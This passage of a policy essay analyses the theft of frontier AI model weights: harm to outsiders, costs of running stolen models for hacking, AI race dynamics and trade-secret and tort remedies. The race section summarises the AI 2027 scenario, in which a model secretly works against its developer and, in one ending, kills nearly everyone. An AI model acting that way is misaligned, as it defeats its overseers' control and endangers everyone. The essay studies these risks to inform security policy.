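The harm also continues after the lead ends. An attacker who uses a stolen model can leave a hidden way back into a power company's systems or keep secrets copied from a government office. The early weeks matter most, because defenders need them to fix their software. Anthropic held Mythos back to give defenders that time, and a theft in April would have taken it away.

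The lag also depends on companies continuing to publish their models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that Washington debated a ban and decided against it. If the main publishers stopped, a stolen model could stay ahead of the free alternatives for years, and each theft would do more harm.

### The bill for running a stolen model

A thief saves the cost of training a model but still has to pay to run it. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that this makes stolen weights less valuable than they look. Developers can improve a model by training it on more data or by giving it more computing power to work on each question. The thief, like the developer, has to pay for that extra computing on every question.

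*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) considers a future in which training stays at about the scale of GPT-4 while the computing power used to produce answers grows a hundredfold. Stealing the weights would then save only the cost of training a model like GPT-4, which was falling about fourfold a year. Running the stolen model as widely as the leading ones would cost far more than training it had. Ord expects open-weight models to become less useful and less dangerous for the same reason.

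That argument is good for a thief who wants to compete for the developer's customers, since serving millions of people takes many chips. It is weaker for a thief who wants to break into a few dozen companies. AISI used up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on its simulated network, which cost about $85 with Opus 4.6. Anthropic charged its partners $25 per million input tokens for Mythos, and most of the tokens in such a long run are likely to be input, so an attempt would cost around $2,500. Mythos succeeded in three attempts out of ten, so an attacker would pay about $8,000 for each network it took over, which is very little compared with the damage that taking over a company's systems can do.

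Running costs still keep some people from using a stolen model. A file of 1.56 terabytes doesn't fit on an ordinary computer's graphics chip, so a lone hacker would have to rent a group of expensive machines, whose owner might ask what they were for. Ord's argument also depends on how developers use computing power. If they use it to improve the model during training, the results end up in the weights, and the thief gets them without paying for that computation.

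### When a leak leaves outsiders better off

The net external harm of a theft is the harm to victims minus what others gain, and those gains could be large if the thief posts the weights online. AISI lists several advantages of open-weight models that would also apply to a leaked one. People can run the model without sending private data to a company, adapt it to their own work, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Outside researchers can study its internals, as some safety research requires and as AISI's own staff do with open models.

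Mozilla gives examples of what people build when they control their own models. A broadcaster in New Zealand makes speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa can diagnose cassava disease by pointing a phone at a leaf, even without a signal. Neither project needed a frontier model, but both show that companies selling access don't serve everyone who could benefit.

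The most obvious gain from a leak is lower prices, but much of that gain is a transfer from the developer to its customers. Suppose a developer charges a million customers $100 a month for a model that costs $60 a month per customer to run. The weights leak, other companies start to offer the same model, and the price falls to $60. The customers save $40 million a month, and the developer loses the same amount. If 200,000 more people sign up, and the service is worth $80 a month to them on average, they gain another $4 million. External harm is then minus $44 million a month, but this overstates the benefit of the leak, because society as a whole gains only $4 million.

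The gains also last only as long as the lag, because the public could have downloaded such a model some months later anyway. In this example, a five-month lag would leave society $20 million better off. A company that knowingly sells a stolen model can expect a lawsuit, so hospitals and cloud providers would probably avoid the model, while criminals would not be deterred. A leak is therefore likely to bring fewer benefits than a voluntary release of the same model, with much the same misuse.

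Better defence would be a more important gain from a leak than lower prices. Attackers and defenders look for the same flaws, and once defenders fix one, no attacker can use it. Anthropic first gave Mythos to about fifty organisations, which left out nearly every hospital, school and small software firm. A leak would have let those left out use it to check their own systems. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can later stop millions.

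The same article quotes Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, replying that attackers move faster. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot. This seems right about the organisations a leak would supposedly help most, since a school with no security staff can do little with a list of 300 flaws. The case for a leak has also weakened because qualified defenders no longer need one. In October 2026 Anthropic opened its strongest hacking models to security professionals who pass its checks.

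These gains depend on the thief publishing the model, as happened with Meta's LLaMA. An intelligence service that steals a model has no reason to share it with farmers or hospitals, and it may use the model to obtain other people's secrets.

The defensive argument also applies mainly to software. A company can fix a flaw in a browser and send the fix to everyone within weeks, but nobody can update human immunity that way. If a leaked model helped someone make a biological weapon, defenders would gain much less from having the same model. Even a small chance of such an attack can outweigh the everyday benefits of a leak. If a leak added one chance in 10,000 of an attack that cost the world $1 trillion, the expected harm would be $100 million, five times the $20 million that society gained from cheaper access.

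## Does better security slow the AI race or speed it up?

A theft can harm outsiders through what the thief does with the model, and it can also change how other developers behave. Many people who work on AI safety see the field as a race in which companies and governments try to reach very powerful AI first and take fewer precautions when the contest is close. If theft makes developers hurry, everyone bears the added risk of an accident.

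Others think security speeds up the race, because a developer that can keep its model to itself has more to gain from winning. Nobody has measured how theft affects the race, so both sides rely on scenarios, formal models and reasoning about incentives.

### The leader's margin

The usual argument for security starts from the leader's margin, the time a rival would need to catch up. The leader can use part of that time to test a model and fix its faults without losing first place.

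Suppose the leader needs four months to build its next model. Its rival is six months behind and has half the computing power, so the same step takes the rival eight months. The rival needs 14 months in total, six to catch up and eight to take the step, so the leader can spend up to ten extra months on safety and still finish first. If the rival steals the current model, it needs only the eight months, and the leader has four to spare. If the rival also had as much computing power as the leader, the leader would have no spare time.

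As with misuse, a thief gains most from a model that is not yet on sale. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) points out that a country close behind the leader would have to steal such models to reach the cutting edge.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, illustrates this argument. Early in 2027, Chinese spies steal Agent-2, a model that greatly speeds up AI research, from the fictional American company OpenBrain. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, which do little damage because China has already moved much of its computing behind strong security. Months later, OpenBrain finds signs that its newest model is working against it. A small committee of executives and officials must decide whether to pause, with China only about two months behind. In one ending they continue and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone,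 while in the other they slow down and regain control.

The scenario shows how a theft could lead to a disaster, but its plot is invented, so it gives little evidence of how likely that is. The theft is also only part of the cause, since the committee would face the same choice if China had closed the gap through its own research.

### Slowing down with a rival behind

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for AI companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a full stop, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He proposes, among other measures, a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger model to help build later ones. Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that an extra year or two of work on alignment (making models behave as intended)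 could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

A developer that waited to use its model would struggle to stay ahead if a rival could steal it in the meantime. The rival could put the model to work on AI research immediately while the developer held back. Security is therefore close to a precondition for a company or country that wants to slow down alone, at least when the rival is strong enough to make good use of the model.

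Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that applying the 60- to 90-day wait to every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by a median of 3.5 to 5 months. In the example above, the leader could easily absorb that delay with ten spare months, but might not with four.

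Lifland thinks safety requires many years of slowdown and that the American lead is much shorter than that, so the United States would probably need an agreement with China. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the country has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Even in the better of two futures that Anthropic has sketched, American models lead by only 12 to 24 months, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. That future also requires the government to tighten chip controls and crack down on distillation.

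Weight security matters most to the race if making AI safe takes between a few months and two years. The leader would have time to do that work even after a theft if it takes only a few weeks, and protecting a one-year lead won't be enough if it takes a decade.

A longer margin also does no good unless the leader uses it for safety rather than just to extend its lead. Anthropic has agreed to try a 14-day waiting period. Lifland estimates that keeping to it throughout would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks, which is a start but would use only a small part of a six-month lead.

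*America First*, a Substack essay, notes that people often worry that China will overtake the United States while also saying that Chinese models advance by copying American ones. If Chinese developers depend that heavily on copying, slowing American models might slow everyone, because a developer that only copies can catch up with the leader but cannot pass it.

The main concern is a rival that can steal a model and then improve it. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that a model's quality depends mainly on the computing power used to train it, and that most advances by one country quickly spread to the other or are stolen. If so, the American advantage in chips preserves some of the lead even after a theft, as in the example with the slower rival. AI Frontiers cautions that this advantage may not last, because China has more energy infrastructure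 and is willing to build at scale.

### A bigger prize for winning

*Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues instead that each step towards better security might make racing to build powerful AI more attractive. It compares two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, a company could not profit from training one and a government could not gain a military edge from it, so hardly anybody would pay for powerful AI except as philanthropy. If theft were impossible, whoever built the most powerful AI first could dominate everyone else, so everybody would have a strong reason to race.

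We can quantify this argument with a standard model of contests that Tullock introduced in 1980. Two sides each spend money on winning, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If the prize is worth V to the winner and nothing to the loser, each side does best by spending V/4. If one side spent more or less than this while the other still spent V/4, its expected winnings minus its spending would fall.

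Suppose two sides are racing to build a model. Sole possession of it is worth $400 billion, but if the loser steals it, neither side has an advantage. If theft is certain, winning is worth nothing extra and neither side spends anything on the race. If the chance of theft is 50 percent, winning is worth $200 billion on average and each side spends $50 billion. If theft is impossible, each side spends $100 billion.

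*The race for an artificial general intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2020) models the race for AI as a contest of this general kind, in which every team pays for its research whether it wins or loses and only the most competitive teams take part. Naudé and Dimitri suggest taxing AI, partly because a smaller payoff would weaken the incentive to race. Theft works a little like such a tax because it also reduces the winner's payoff, but the money goes to the thief instead of the government.

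Developers already spend heavily even though their security is weak, which counts against this argument. *Hot Take* raises this objection itself. Its author expected investors to hold back if several governments could steal the result, yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion with the stated aim of building artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people in all areas).

Investors may underestimate the risk of theft, but a simpler explanation is that the thieves most able to steal weights don't take many customers. An intelligence service cannot openly sell a stolen Claude to American businesses. Suppose $300 billion of the $400 billion prize comes from customers the thief can't reach. Each side then spends $75 billion even if theft is certain, and $100 billion if theft is impossible. Perfect security therefore raises spending by a third, whereas in the first version of the example it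 raised spending from zero.

This makes the argument fairly weak for companies that mainly want sales. It is stronger for governments that want a military advantage, because a rival's copy of the weights directly destroys that advantage. Better security could make a government more willing to fund a huge project. It could also push the rival government to start its own, since the rival could no longer rely on spies to keep up.

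*Hot Take* leaves out misuse and acknowledges that people mainly worried about misuse have a much stronger reason to want security. It adds that a developer that expects theft might decide not to build dangerous abilities. But developers with weak security have kept building models that are better at hacking, so the prospect of theft doesn't seem to restrain them much.

Security can also change who wins the race. AI Frontiers warns that, because strict security slows research, less careful companies might reach transformative AI first. If security lengthened the leader's four-month step to five months, the leader would lose one month of its margin to protect the six months it would lose in a theft. Counting only the margin, that trade is worthwhile if the chance of theft is above about one in six.

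### What the race models imply

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models the first argument formally. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, because safety precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

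A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, and thinks losing is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing safety slightly below s − Δ, for a payoff of about s − Δ. If the runner-up lets the leader win, its payoff is s(1 − e). The runner-up does better by overtaking when s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader can therefore choose safety up to Δ/e, with a maximum of 1, without giving the runner-up a reason to cut corners to overtake it.

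| Leader's margin (Δ) | Chance the AI is safe, total enmity (e = 1) | Chance the AI is safe, milder enmity (e = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 17% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race, a theft that halves the leader's margin also halves its safety, unless the margin was larger than full safety required. A theft that eliminates the margin makes disaster certain in the model, which shows that its numbers should not be read as forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues also find that more teams can increase the danger, so a thief who gives the stolen AI model to other competitors could increase it further.

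The same algebra suggests that many thefts would make no difference. Only the runner-up constrains the leader, and the runner-up may well be another American company. After the rise of DeepSeek, Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, that three to five companies in the United States and one in China were at or near the frontier. If enmity is the same between all teams, a theft that leaves the Chinese company behind the second American one changes nothing.

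The leader's safety depends on how hostile a rival is as well as how far behind it is. A friendly rival that is 0.1 behind with an enmity of 0.2 holds the leader to 50 percent safety, as does a hostile rival that is 0.4 behind with an enmity of 0.8. If the hostile rival steals enough to halve its gap, the leader's safety falls to 25 percent. So the case for keeping weights from a foreign government depends partly on how much worse losing would seem to that government than to a company.

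In the model, the danger also increases as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. Stealing a rival's AI model reveals how capable the rival is, so theft could increase the risk in two ways. But the model assumes that teams know the range of capabilities they might face. A government without that knowledge might assume the worst about a rival and race harder, in which case better security could do harm.

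These results follow from strong assumptions in Armstrong's model. The prize is fixed and teams don't choose how much to spend, so the model cannot show the effect that *Hot Take* warns about. It also assumes that taking more care always slows a team down, that there is only one winner, and that a single decision settles the outcome. In the contest model, players choose how much to spend but have no safety to give up. These omissions largely explain why theft looks harmful in Armstrong's model and useful in the contest model.

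*The IAEA Solution*, a 2022 paper by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, models a race between states. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and checks that they aren't making weapons. In the model, a leading state can share knowledge with a laggard if the laggard gives up the race. Both can gain, because the laggard gets part of the technology without the risk of racing for it, and the leader no longer has to hurry.

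Under this bargain, a narrower gap comes with less danger because the laggard has agreed to stop. Theft also narrows the gap, but the thief promises nothing in return and the leader has less left to offer. The bargain works only if the leader controls what the laggard learns and can check that it keeps its promise. Salib (2026) gives some reason to think China would want such terms, arguing in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place.

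### Who ends up with the power

If nobody could steal a frontier model, its owner might stay ahead for a long time. Whether that is good depends on who the owner is. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold wants the riskiest models treated much like state secrets because he fears that theft or sabotage could help China get advanced AI first and, with it, a monopoly on global power. Amodei has a similar main fear in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), which is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States and use them to gain permanent military superiority.

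But Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei also calls AI companies a tier of risk, because they control large data centres and can influence huge numbers of users. Some people in China see it the same way. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, asked readers of his blog to guess what society would look like if Anthropic controlled the most advanced AI forever. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Liu wants frontier AI to be open and cheap for everyone. He expects it to destroy his own specialism, but he keeps working on it because he thinks other companies would build it anyway.

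Theft is a poor way to address Liu's concern. If a state steals the weights and keeps them to itself, two actors have them instead of one, and everyone else is still shut out. The two may restrain each other, but a thief with fewer scruples than the developer could also make things worse. Publishing the weights would spread power more widely, but it would also give criminals access to them.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) predict in *Superintelligence Strategy* that if one state tries to control superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) alone, others will sabotage the project with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. They also want weights guarded, mainly to keep them from terrorists and other rogue groups.

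Deterrence of this kind works better if each side can see roughly what the other is doing, which bears on how much protection against states is wise. A laboratory that no spy could enter would be safer from theft, but a nervous government that could not tell how close the project was to success might bomb it. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage, and thinks Amodei has not shown that a lead in AI would lead to military domination.

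Security experts are less divided. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks what the field should do, with help from more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere. Its top priority is a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging important AI assets. Some of its authors disclose that they sell security services to AI companies, so RAND had independent reviewers check the work. A credible threat to punish theft could protect a model without sealing off the laboratory, which would avoid some of the danger of secrecy.

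## Why can damages paid to the developer not compensate the public?

Economists who call precautions against theft wasteful rely on trade-secret law to provide a credible threat of punishment, which would let a developer spend less on security. The main civil remedy in the United States is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which lets the owner of a stolen secret sue in federal court. The Act does not give that right to people the thief later attacks.

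Model weights almost certainly qualify for trade-secret protection, which requires that the owner took reasonable measures to keep the information secret and that the information is valuable because others don't have it. In *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, Tishler (2026) argues from a trade-secret lawyer's point of view that frontier weights easily meet both requirements. Distillation is a harder case because the law allows reverse engineering.

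### What the owner can claim

A court can order the thief to stop using the stolen weights. In extraordinary circumstances, a judge can also send federal officers to seize them before the accused learns of the case. These orders help the public more than any award of money, because a thief who loses the only copy can't use it to attack anybody. But somebody has to find the thief while there are still few copies, and no order can make the weights secret again once they are online.

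Congress made seizure hard to get, partly to protect third parties, and the judge must weigh the harm that a seizure might do to them. The U.S. Code does not similarly require the judge to weigh the harm that the theft itself might do to third parties, although American judges do generally consider the public interest before granting an ordinary injunction.

The other remedies are monetary. Suppose a developer earns $900 million a year as the only seller of a model. A rival steals the weights and sells the same model, competition pushes the price down, and each company earns $400 million.

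| Remedy | How the court works it out | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Actual loss | Profit the owner lost because of the theft | $500 million |
| Unjust enrichment | The thief's gain, where the owner's loss doesn't already cover it | Probably nothing more |
| Reasonable royalty, in place of the two above | The fee a willing buyer and seller would have agreed | Unclear, since the developer would want at least $500 million and the rival would pay at most $400 million |
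| Exemplary damages, for wilful and malicious theft | Up to twice the damages above | Up to $1 billion more |

If criminals then used the rival's copy to do $2 billion of damage to other people, none of these figures would change, because each is based on what the owner lost or what the thief gained.

The right to sue is just as narrow, because it belongs to the secret's owner. The U.S. Code's definition of an owner can include someone who holds a licence to the secret, so a cloud company that hosts a model for its developer might also be able to sue. The Attorney General can ask for an injunction but not for damages. A hospital that the criminals attacked cannot sue under the Act, and an owner who wins can keep all of the damages.

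The rules could even send the victims' money to the developer. If a gang uses a stolen model to extort $50 million from hospitals, that sum is arguably unjust enrichment caused by the theft, and the developer could claim it. The hospitals could sue under other laws, but they would compete with the developer for whatever the gang had left.

### Lost profits or the thief's gains

The choice between the two main measures of damages, lost profits and unjust enrichment, does matter to the companies involved. *Lost Profits and Unjust Enrichment damages for the misappropriation of trade secrets* (Franzoni and Kaushik, 2022) models an owner and an equally efficient rival who sell the same product. The rival either steals the technology or pays to develop it honestly. The owner cannot tell which until a trial, and a thief has only a small chance of escaping liability.

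In the example above, if the court awards lost profits, the thief pays the owner $500 million after earning $400 million. The thief ends up $100 million worse off than if it had stayed out of the market, and the owner is back at $900 million. If the court awards the thief's gains instead, the thief breaks even and the owner has $800 million.

The damages rule also affects how the firms compete before the trial. If the thief must pay for the owner's lost profits, each sale it takes from the owner increases the damages, so it sells less and prices stay higher. If the court will instead award the owner the thief's profits, the owner competes less hard against a rival it suspects, because it has a stake in that rival's profits. An honest rival benefits from this restraint too. Franzoni and Kaushik conclude that lost profits are better for the owner, but that awarding the thief's gains leads to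 less theft, because honest development becomes more profitable, and causes less waste from high prices.

The result can reverse when the thief is a much stronger business than the developer. Suppose the rival has more chips and more customers, and earns $700 million with the stolen model while the developer still earns $400 million. The developer's lost profits are still $500 million, so a thief who pays them in full keeps $200 million. The American statute prevents this by letting the owner claim the thief's extra gain on top of the lost profits.

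The economic model includes only two firms and their customers, and the only social cost it measures comes from high prices. It leaves out third parties, such as a hospital attacked with a stolen AI model. That omission is reasonable for the products usually at issue in trade-secret cases, such as radios and printing presses. The economic model also assumes that the thief sells something and can pay damages, which may be false of the people who would do the most harm with a frontier model.

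Courts can value the thief's gain in other ways, but these have the same limit. According to the National Law Review, a court may ask what a prudent investor would have paid for the secret. Franzoni and Kaushik mention another measure, the development costs that the thief avoided. By that measure, someone who stole GPT-4 would owe roughly the $78 million that its training reportedly cost, whatever anyone later did with it. Typical awards are far smaller. Franzoni and Kaushik cite a review of court cases from 1950 to 2015 that found an average award of about $3 million in federal court, and exemplary damages in about a third of all cases.

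### Would a large enough penalty solve the problem?

A defender of the classic argument could reasonably reply that damages don't have to reach the victims if they deter the theft, because a thief cares how much it will have to pay, not who gets the money. On this view, the law could set the penalty equal to the total harm, including harm to outsiders, without relying on the developer's security.

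The economist Gary Becker showed in 1968 that if the courts catch only some thieves, the penalty has to equal the harm divided by the chance of being caught. In the example, the theft costs the developer $500 million and outsiders $2 billion, or $2.5 billion in all. If one thief in ten is caught, the right penalty is $25 billion. A thief then expects to pay $2.5 billion and will steal only if the model is worth more than that.

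Damages under present law are far too low to deter the theft. The developer could win at most $1.5 billion, which is its $500 million loss plus twice that in exemplary damages. A thief with a one-in-ten chance of having to pay that expects to lose $150 million and gain $400 million, so the theft is still profitable. Damages would deter the thief only if the chance of having to pay exceeded about 27 percent.

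Congress could raise the cap, but it would then have to decide who gets the money. A developer that collects $25 billion for a $500 million loss would have reason to want its weights stolen. To avoid this kind of problem, Mitchell Polinsky and Yeon-Koo Che suggested in 1991 letting the plaintiff receive a different sum from the one the defendant pays. The state could keep the rest or use it to compensate victims.

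With that change the reply is sound in principle. It works well against a company with assets, a reputation and customers in countries whose courts cooperate. In 2020 a Chicago jury awarded Motorola $764.6 million against Hytera, a Chinese radio maker that had hired three Motorola engineers in Malaysia and used the documents they took. A judge later reduced the award, but it was still large enough to matter to a rival that sells around the world.

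### Thieves who will not pay

A rival like Hytera mostly wants to sell the stolen product, so its theft comes closest to a pure transfer. The reply is much weaker for the thieves who worry people most.

Many thieves go unidentified, and RAND's experts thought that most state attacks stay secret. If the chance of catching a thief is one in a thousand, the right penalty in the example rises to $2.5 trillion, which no thief could pay. If there is no chance of catching thieves, no penalty will deter them.

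Catching the thief may not be enough either if the thief has posted the weights online. The Act covers people who use a secret when they know, or have reason to know, that somebody stole it. Tishler points out that this rule suits secrets that pass between identifiable people or companies. She doubts that it fits a start-up that downloads a model from a public website, many steps removed from the theft.

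The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 also shields foreign governments from most lawsuits in American courts. Its exception for commercial activity may expose a state-owned company that sells a stolen product, but an intelligence service doesn't sell what it steals. In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), an American in Maryland accused the Ethiopian government of infecting his computer with spyware. A federal appeals court blocked the case because the alleged wrong had not taken place entirely in the United States. A spy agency that steals weights while working from its own capital could make the same argument.

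The United States has turned to sanctions partly because lawsuits and prosecutions often fall short when the thieves are overseas, as Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* explains. A law signed in January 2023 lets the government sanction foreigners who commit significant thefts of American trade secrets. King & Spalding's *US Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) describes the law's first use, in February 2026, against the Russian broker Sergey Zelenyuk, his company Operation Zero and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates. Sanctions can hurt a broker who needs banks and foreign partners, but they don't compensate anyone the broker's customers harm, and an intelligence service can largely ignore them.

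Criminal and terrorist groups are often judgment-proof, meaning that they have too little money for damages to matter, or keep it where courts can't reach it. Steven Shavell analysed this problem in 1986. A gang with $5 million that a court could seize faces the same threat from a $2.5 billion penalty as from a $5 million one. Prison can deter such a gang further, but only if the police can arrest its members.

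Money also cannot repair some harms, such as deaths from a disease that a stolen model helped someone spread. A penalty might still deter a thief who wants profit, but not one who wants to kill people. Even a penalty that deters 99 thieves in 100 is poor protection when one successful theft is enough to cause a catastrophe.

### The case of Linwei Ding

Criminal law can reach an employee who steals AI secrets, as the best-known prosecution shows. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. He did not take model weights. Meanwhile, he was founding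 a company in China and told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Espionage carries the longer maximum sentence, 15 years instead of 10, because it requires that the thief intend or know that the offence will benefit a foreign government or one of its agents.

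In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts against Ding and let the theft counts stand. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes him as reasoning that the evidence merely suggested "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Nobody had shown that any of Ding's colleagues in China worked for the state. Chhabria also described the thefts as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

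Ding, a former Google engineer, received a light sentence of one day less than a year in prison, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The outcome could still change, because Ding is appealing his conviction and the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts. In October the State Department sanctioned Ding's company and four other Chinese firms connected with it (ABC News, 2026, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*).

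Prosecutors caught an insider who lived in California, used his own account on his employer's cloud service and advertised his plans to investors. A professional spy would avoid all three mistakes. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that prosecutors usually prove a link to a foreign government through messages, payments or a documented relationship. A careful agency would try not to leave such evidence.

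Even the length of Ding's sentence depended partly on the owner's loss. His lawyers argued for zero to six months on the grounds that Google had suffered no actual loss, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). That is a fair argument for chip documents that he never turned into a product. But the same reasoning would favour a thief who gave a model's weights to hackers and never took a customer from the developer.

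Other cases follow a similar pattern. Anthony Levandowski, who took files from Google's self-driving car project, had to pay about $756,000 in restitution, which the Justice Department reported went to Waymo, the owner of the secrets. President Trump later pardoned him. Chenguang Gong, an engineer in California, stole technology for detecting nuclear missile launches. The judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison but, according to the Justice Department, ordered only $77,408 in restitution. That amount plainly doesn't reflect the danger to the country, though the prison term may.

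### Could victims sue the developer?

If the people harmed by a theft can't recover damages from the thief, they might sue the company that failed to prevent it. Under American law, a person normally has no duty to protect strangers from someone else's crime, but a duty can arise when the person's own conduct creates the opportunity for the crime.

In the earlier car example, the owner leaves the key in the ignition and a thief drives off and hits a pedestrian. A federal appeals court in Washington decided in *Ross v. Hartman* (1943) that the pedestrian can sue the owner. The California Supreme Court decided the opposite in *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), and courts have disagreed ever since.

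Victims have a better chance of compensation when the stolen thing is dangerous in itself. In December 1973, thieves broke into a storage site outside Anchorage that held about 80,000 pounds of explosives and blew it up to hide an earlier theft. The blast damaged buildings, some more than two miles away. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), the Alaska Supreme Court held the companies that kept the explosives strictly liable, so the victims did not have to prove carelessness. The companies were liable even though criminals had caused the explosion, because an explosion was exactly the danger of storing explosives.

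People harmed by a stolen model would rely on *Yukon Equipment*, and the developer would answer with *Bridges v. Kentucky Stone* (1981). In *Bridges*, a thief stole dynamite from a company's store and used it weeks later to blow up a family's house far away in another state. The Indiana Supreme Court refused to hold the company liable because the thief's deliberate act came between the poor storage and the deaths. *Bridges* is the closer match because stolen weights nearly always do their damage somewhere else and some time later.

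The victims would still have one strong argument for strict liability, which American courts are more willing to impose when reasonable care cannot remove the danger. If SL5 security is not yet achievable, a developer that holds a very dangerous model arguably creates a risk that no amount of care can remove. But courts also consider how useful an activity is to the community, and millions of people use these models every day.

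The victims could also sue for ordinary negligence, by showing that the company took less care than a reasonable one would have. A plaintiff would show the jury Anthropic's admission that its security is not good enough. Anthropic would reply that no frontier developer does better, which would help but is not a complete defence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable for sailing without working radios, even though few tugs carried them, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap precaution. Much of what SL4 requires is expensive, so Hand's reasoning would help victims most where a developer had skipped a cheap precaution.

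Legal scholars have begun to apply these rules to AI. In *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), a RAND report, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey find that developers face significant legal risk if they store, train or sell advanced systems without enough care. They also find real uncertainty about how courts would treat crimes that other people commit with a model, and expect states to differ. Gabriel Weil goes further in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), arguing that courts should treat the training and use of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity. That would bring strict liability of the kind Yukon Equipment faced, and storing the weights of such a model would then be hard to separate from the dangerous activity.

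### Causation, proof and money

Even a court that accepted that the developer owed the victims a duty of care would ask how much extra harm the theft caused. In the earlier example of the criminal gang, the developer's carelessness caused only the extra $30 million of damage a month, and the victims would struggle to show which attacks were part of it. The developer's lawyers would also point to free models like GLM-5.3. Once an equally good model is public, the theft causes no extra damage for victims to claim.

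Victims would find it hard to prove that a stolen model contributed to their losses. An attack on a bank doesn't reveal which model helped to plan it, and the logs are on the attacker's machines. The victims might not even know that a model had been stolen. A developer that discovers a theft has good reason to say little about it if every admission invites a lawsuit.

Negligence law would also leave many losses uncompensated. American courts often refuse to compensate people who had no prior dealings with the defendant for financial harm when nobody is hurt and nothing is physically damaged. A patient whose treatment failed during an attack on a hospital could have a claim, but a shop that lost a week of sales because its payment system was down might not.

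Finally, the developer may not have enough money to cover the damages. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion and a stolen copy of its model helps to cause a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The company goes bankrupt and the victims get at most a tenth of what they lost. A developer that anticipates this counts only a tenth of the harm when it decides how much to spend on security. This is the judgment-proof problem again, now applied to the developer instead of the thief. Weil proposes charging companies extra damages in smaller cases that could easily have become disasters, while they can still pay, and requiring them to carry insurance. The extra damages could improve incentives if courts could recognise these near misses, but courts cannot punish a near miss when nobody detects the theft.

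### What compensation does to the developer's incentives

A developer that isn't liable to outsiders considers only its own losses, and damages reduce those. The more fully the law compensates the developer, the less it gains from preventing theft. In the example, a developer that recovers its $500 million in lost profits ends the year with $900 million, the same as if the theft had not happened. It has little to gain from better security, beyond the reasonable measures it must be able to show a court, but the public still loses $2 billion.

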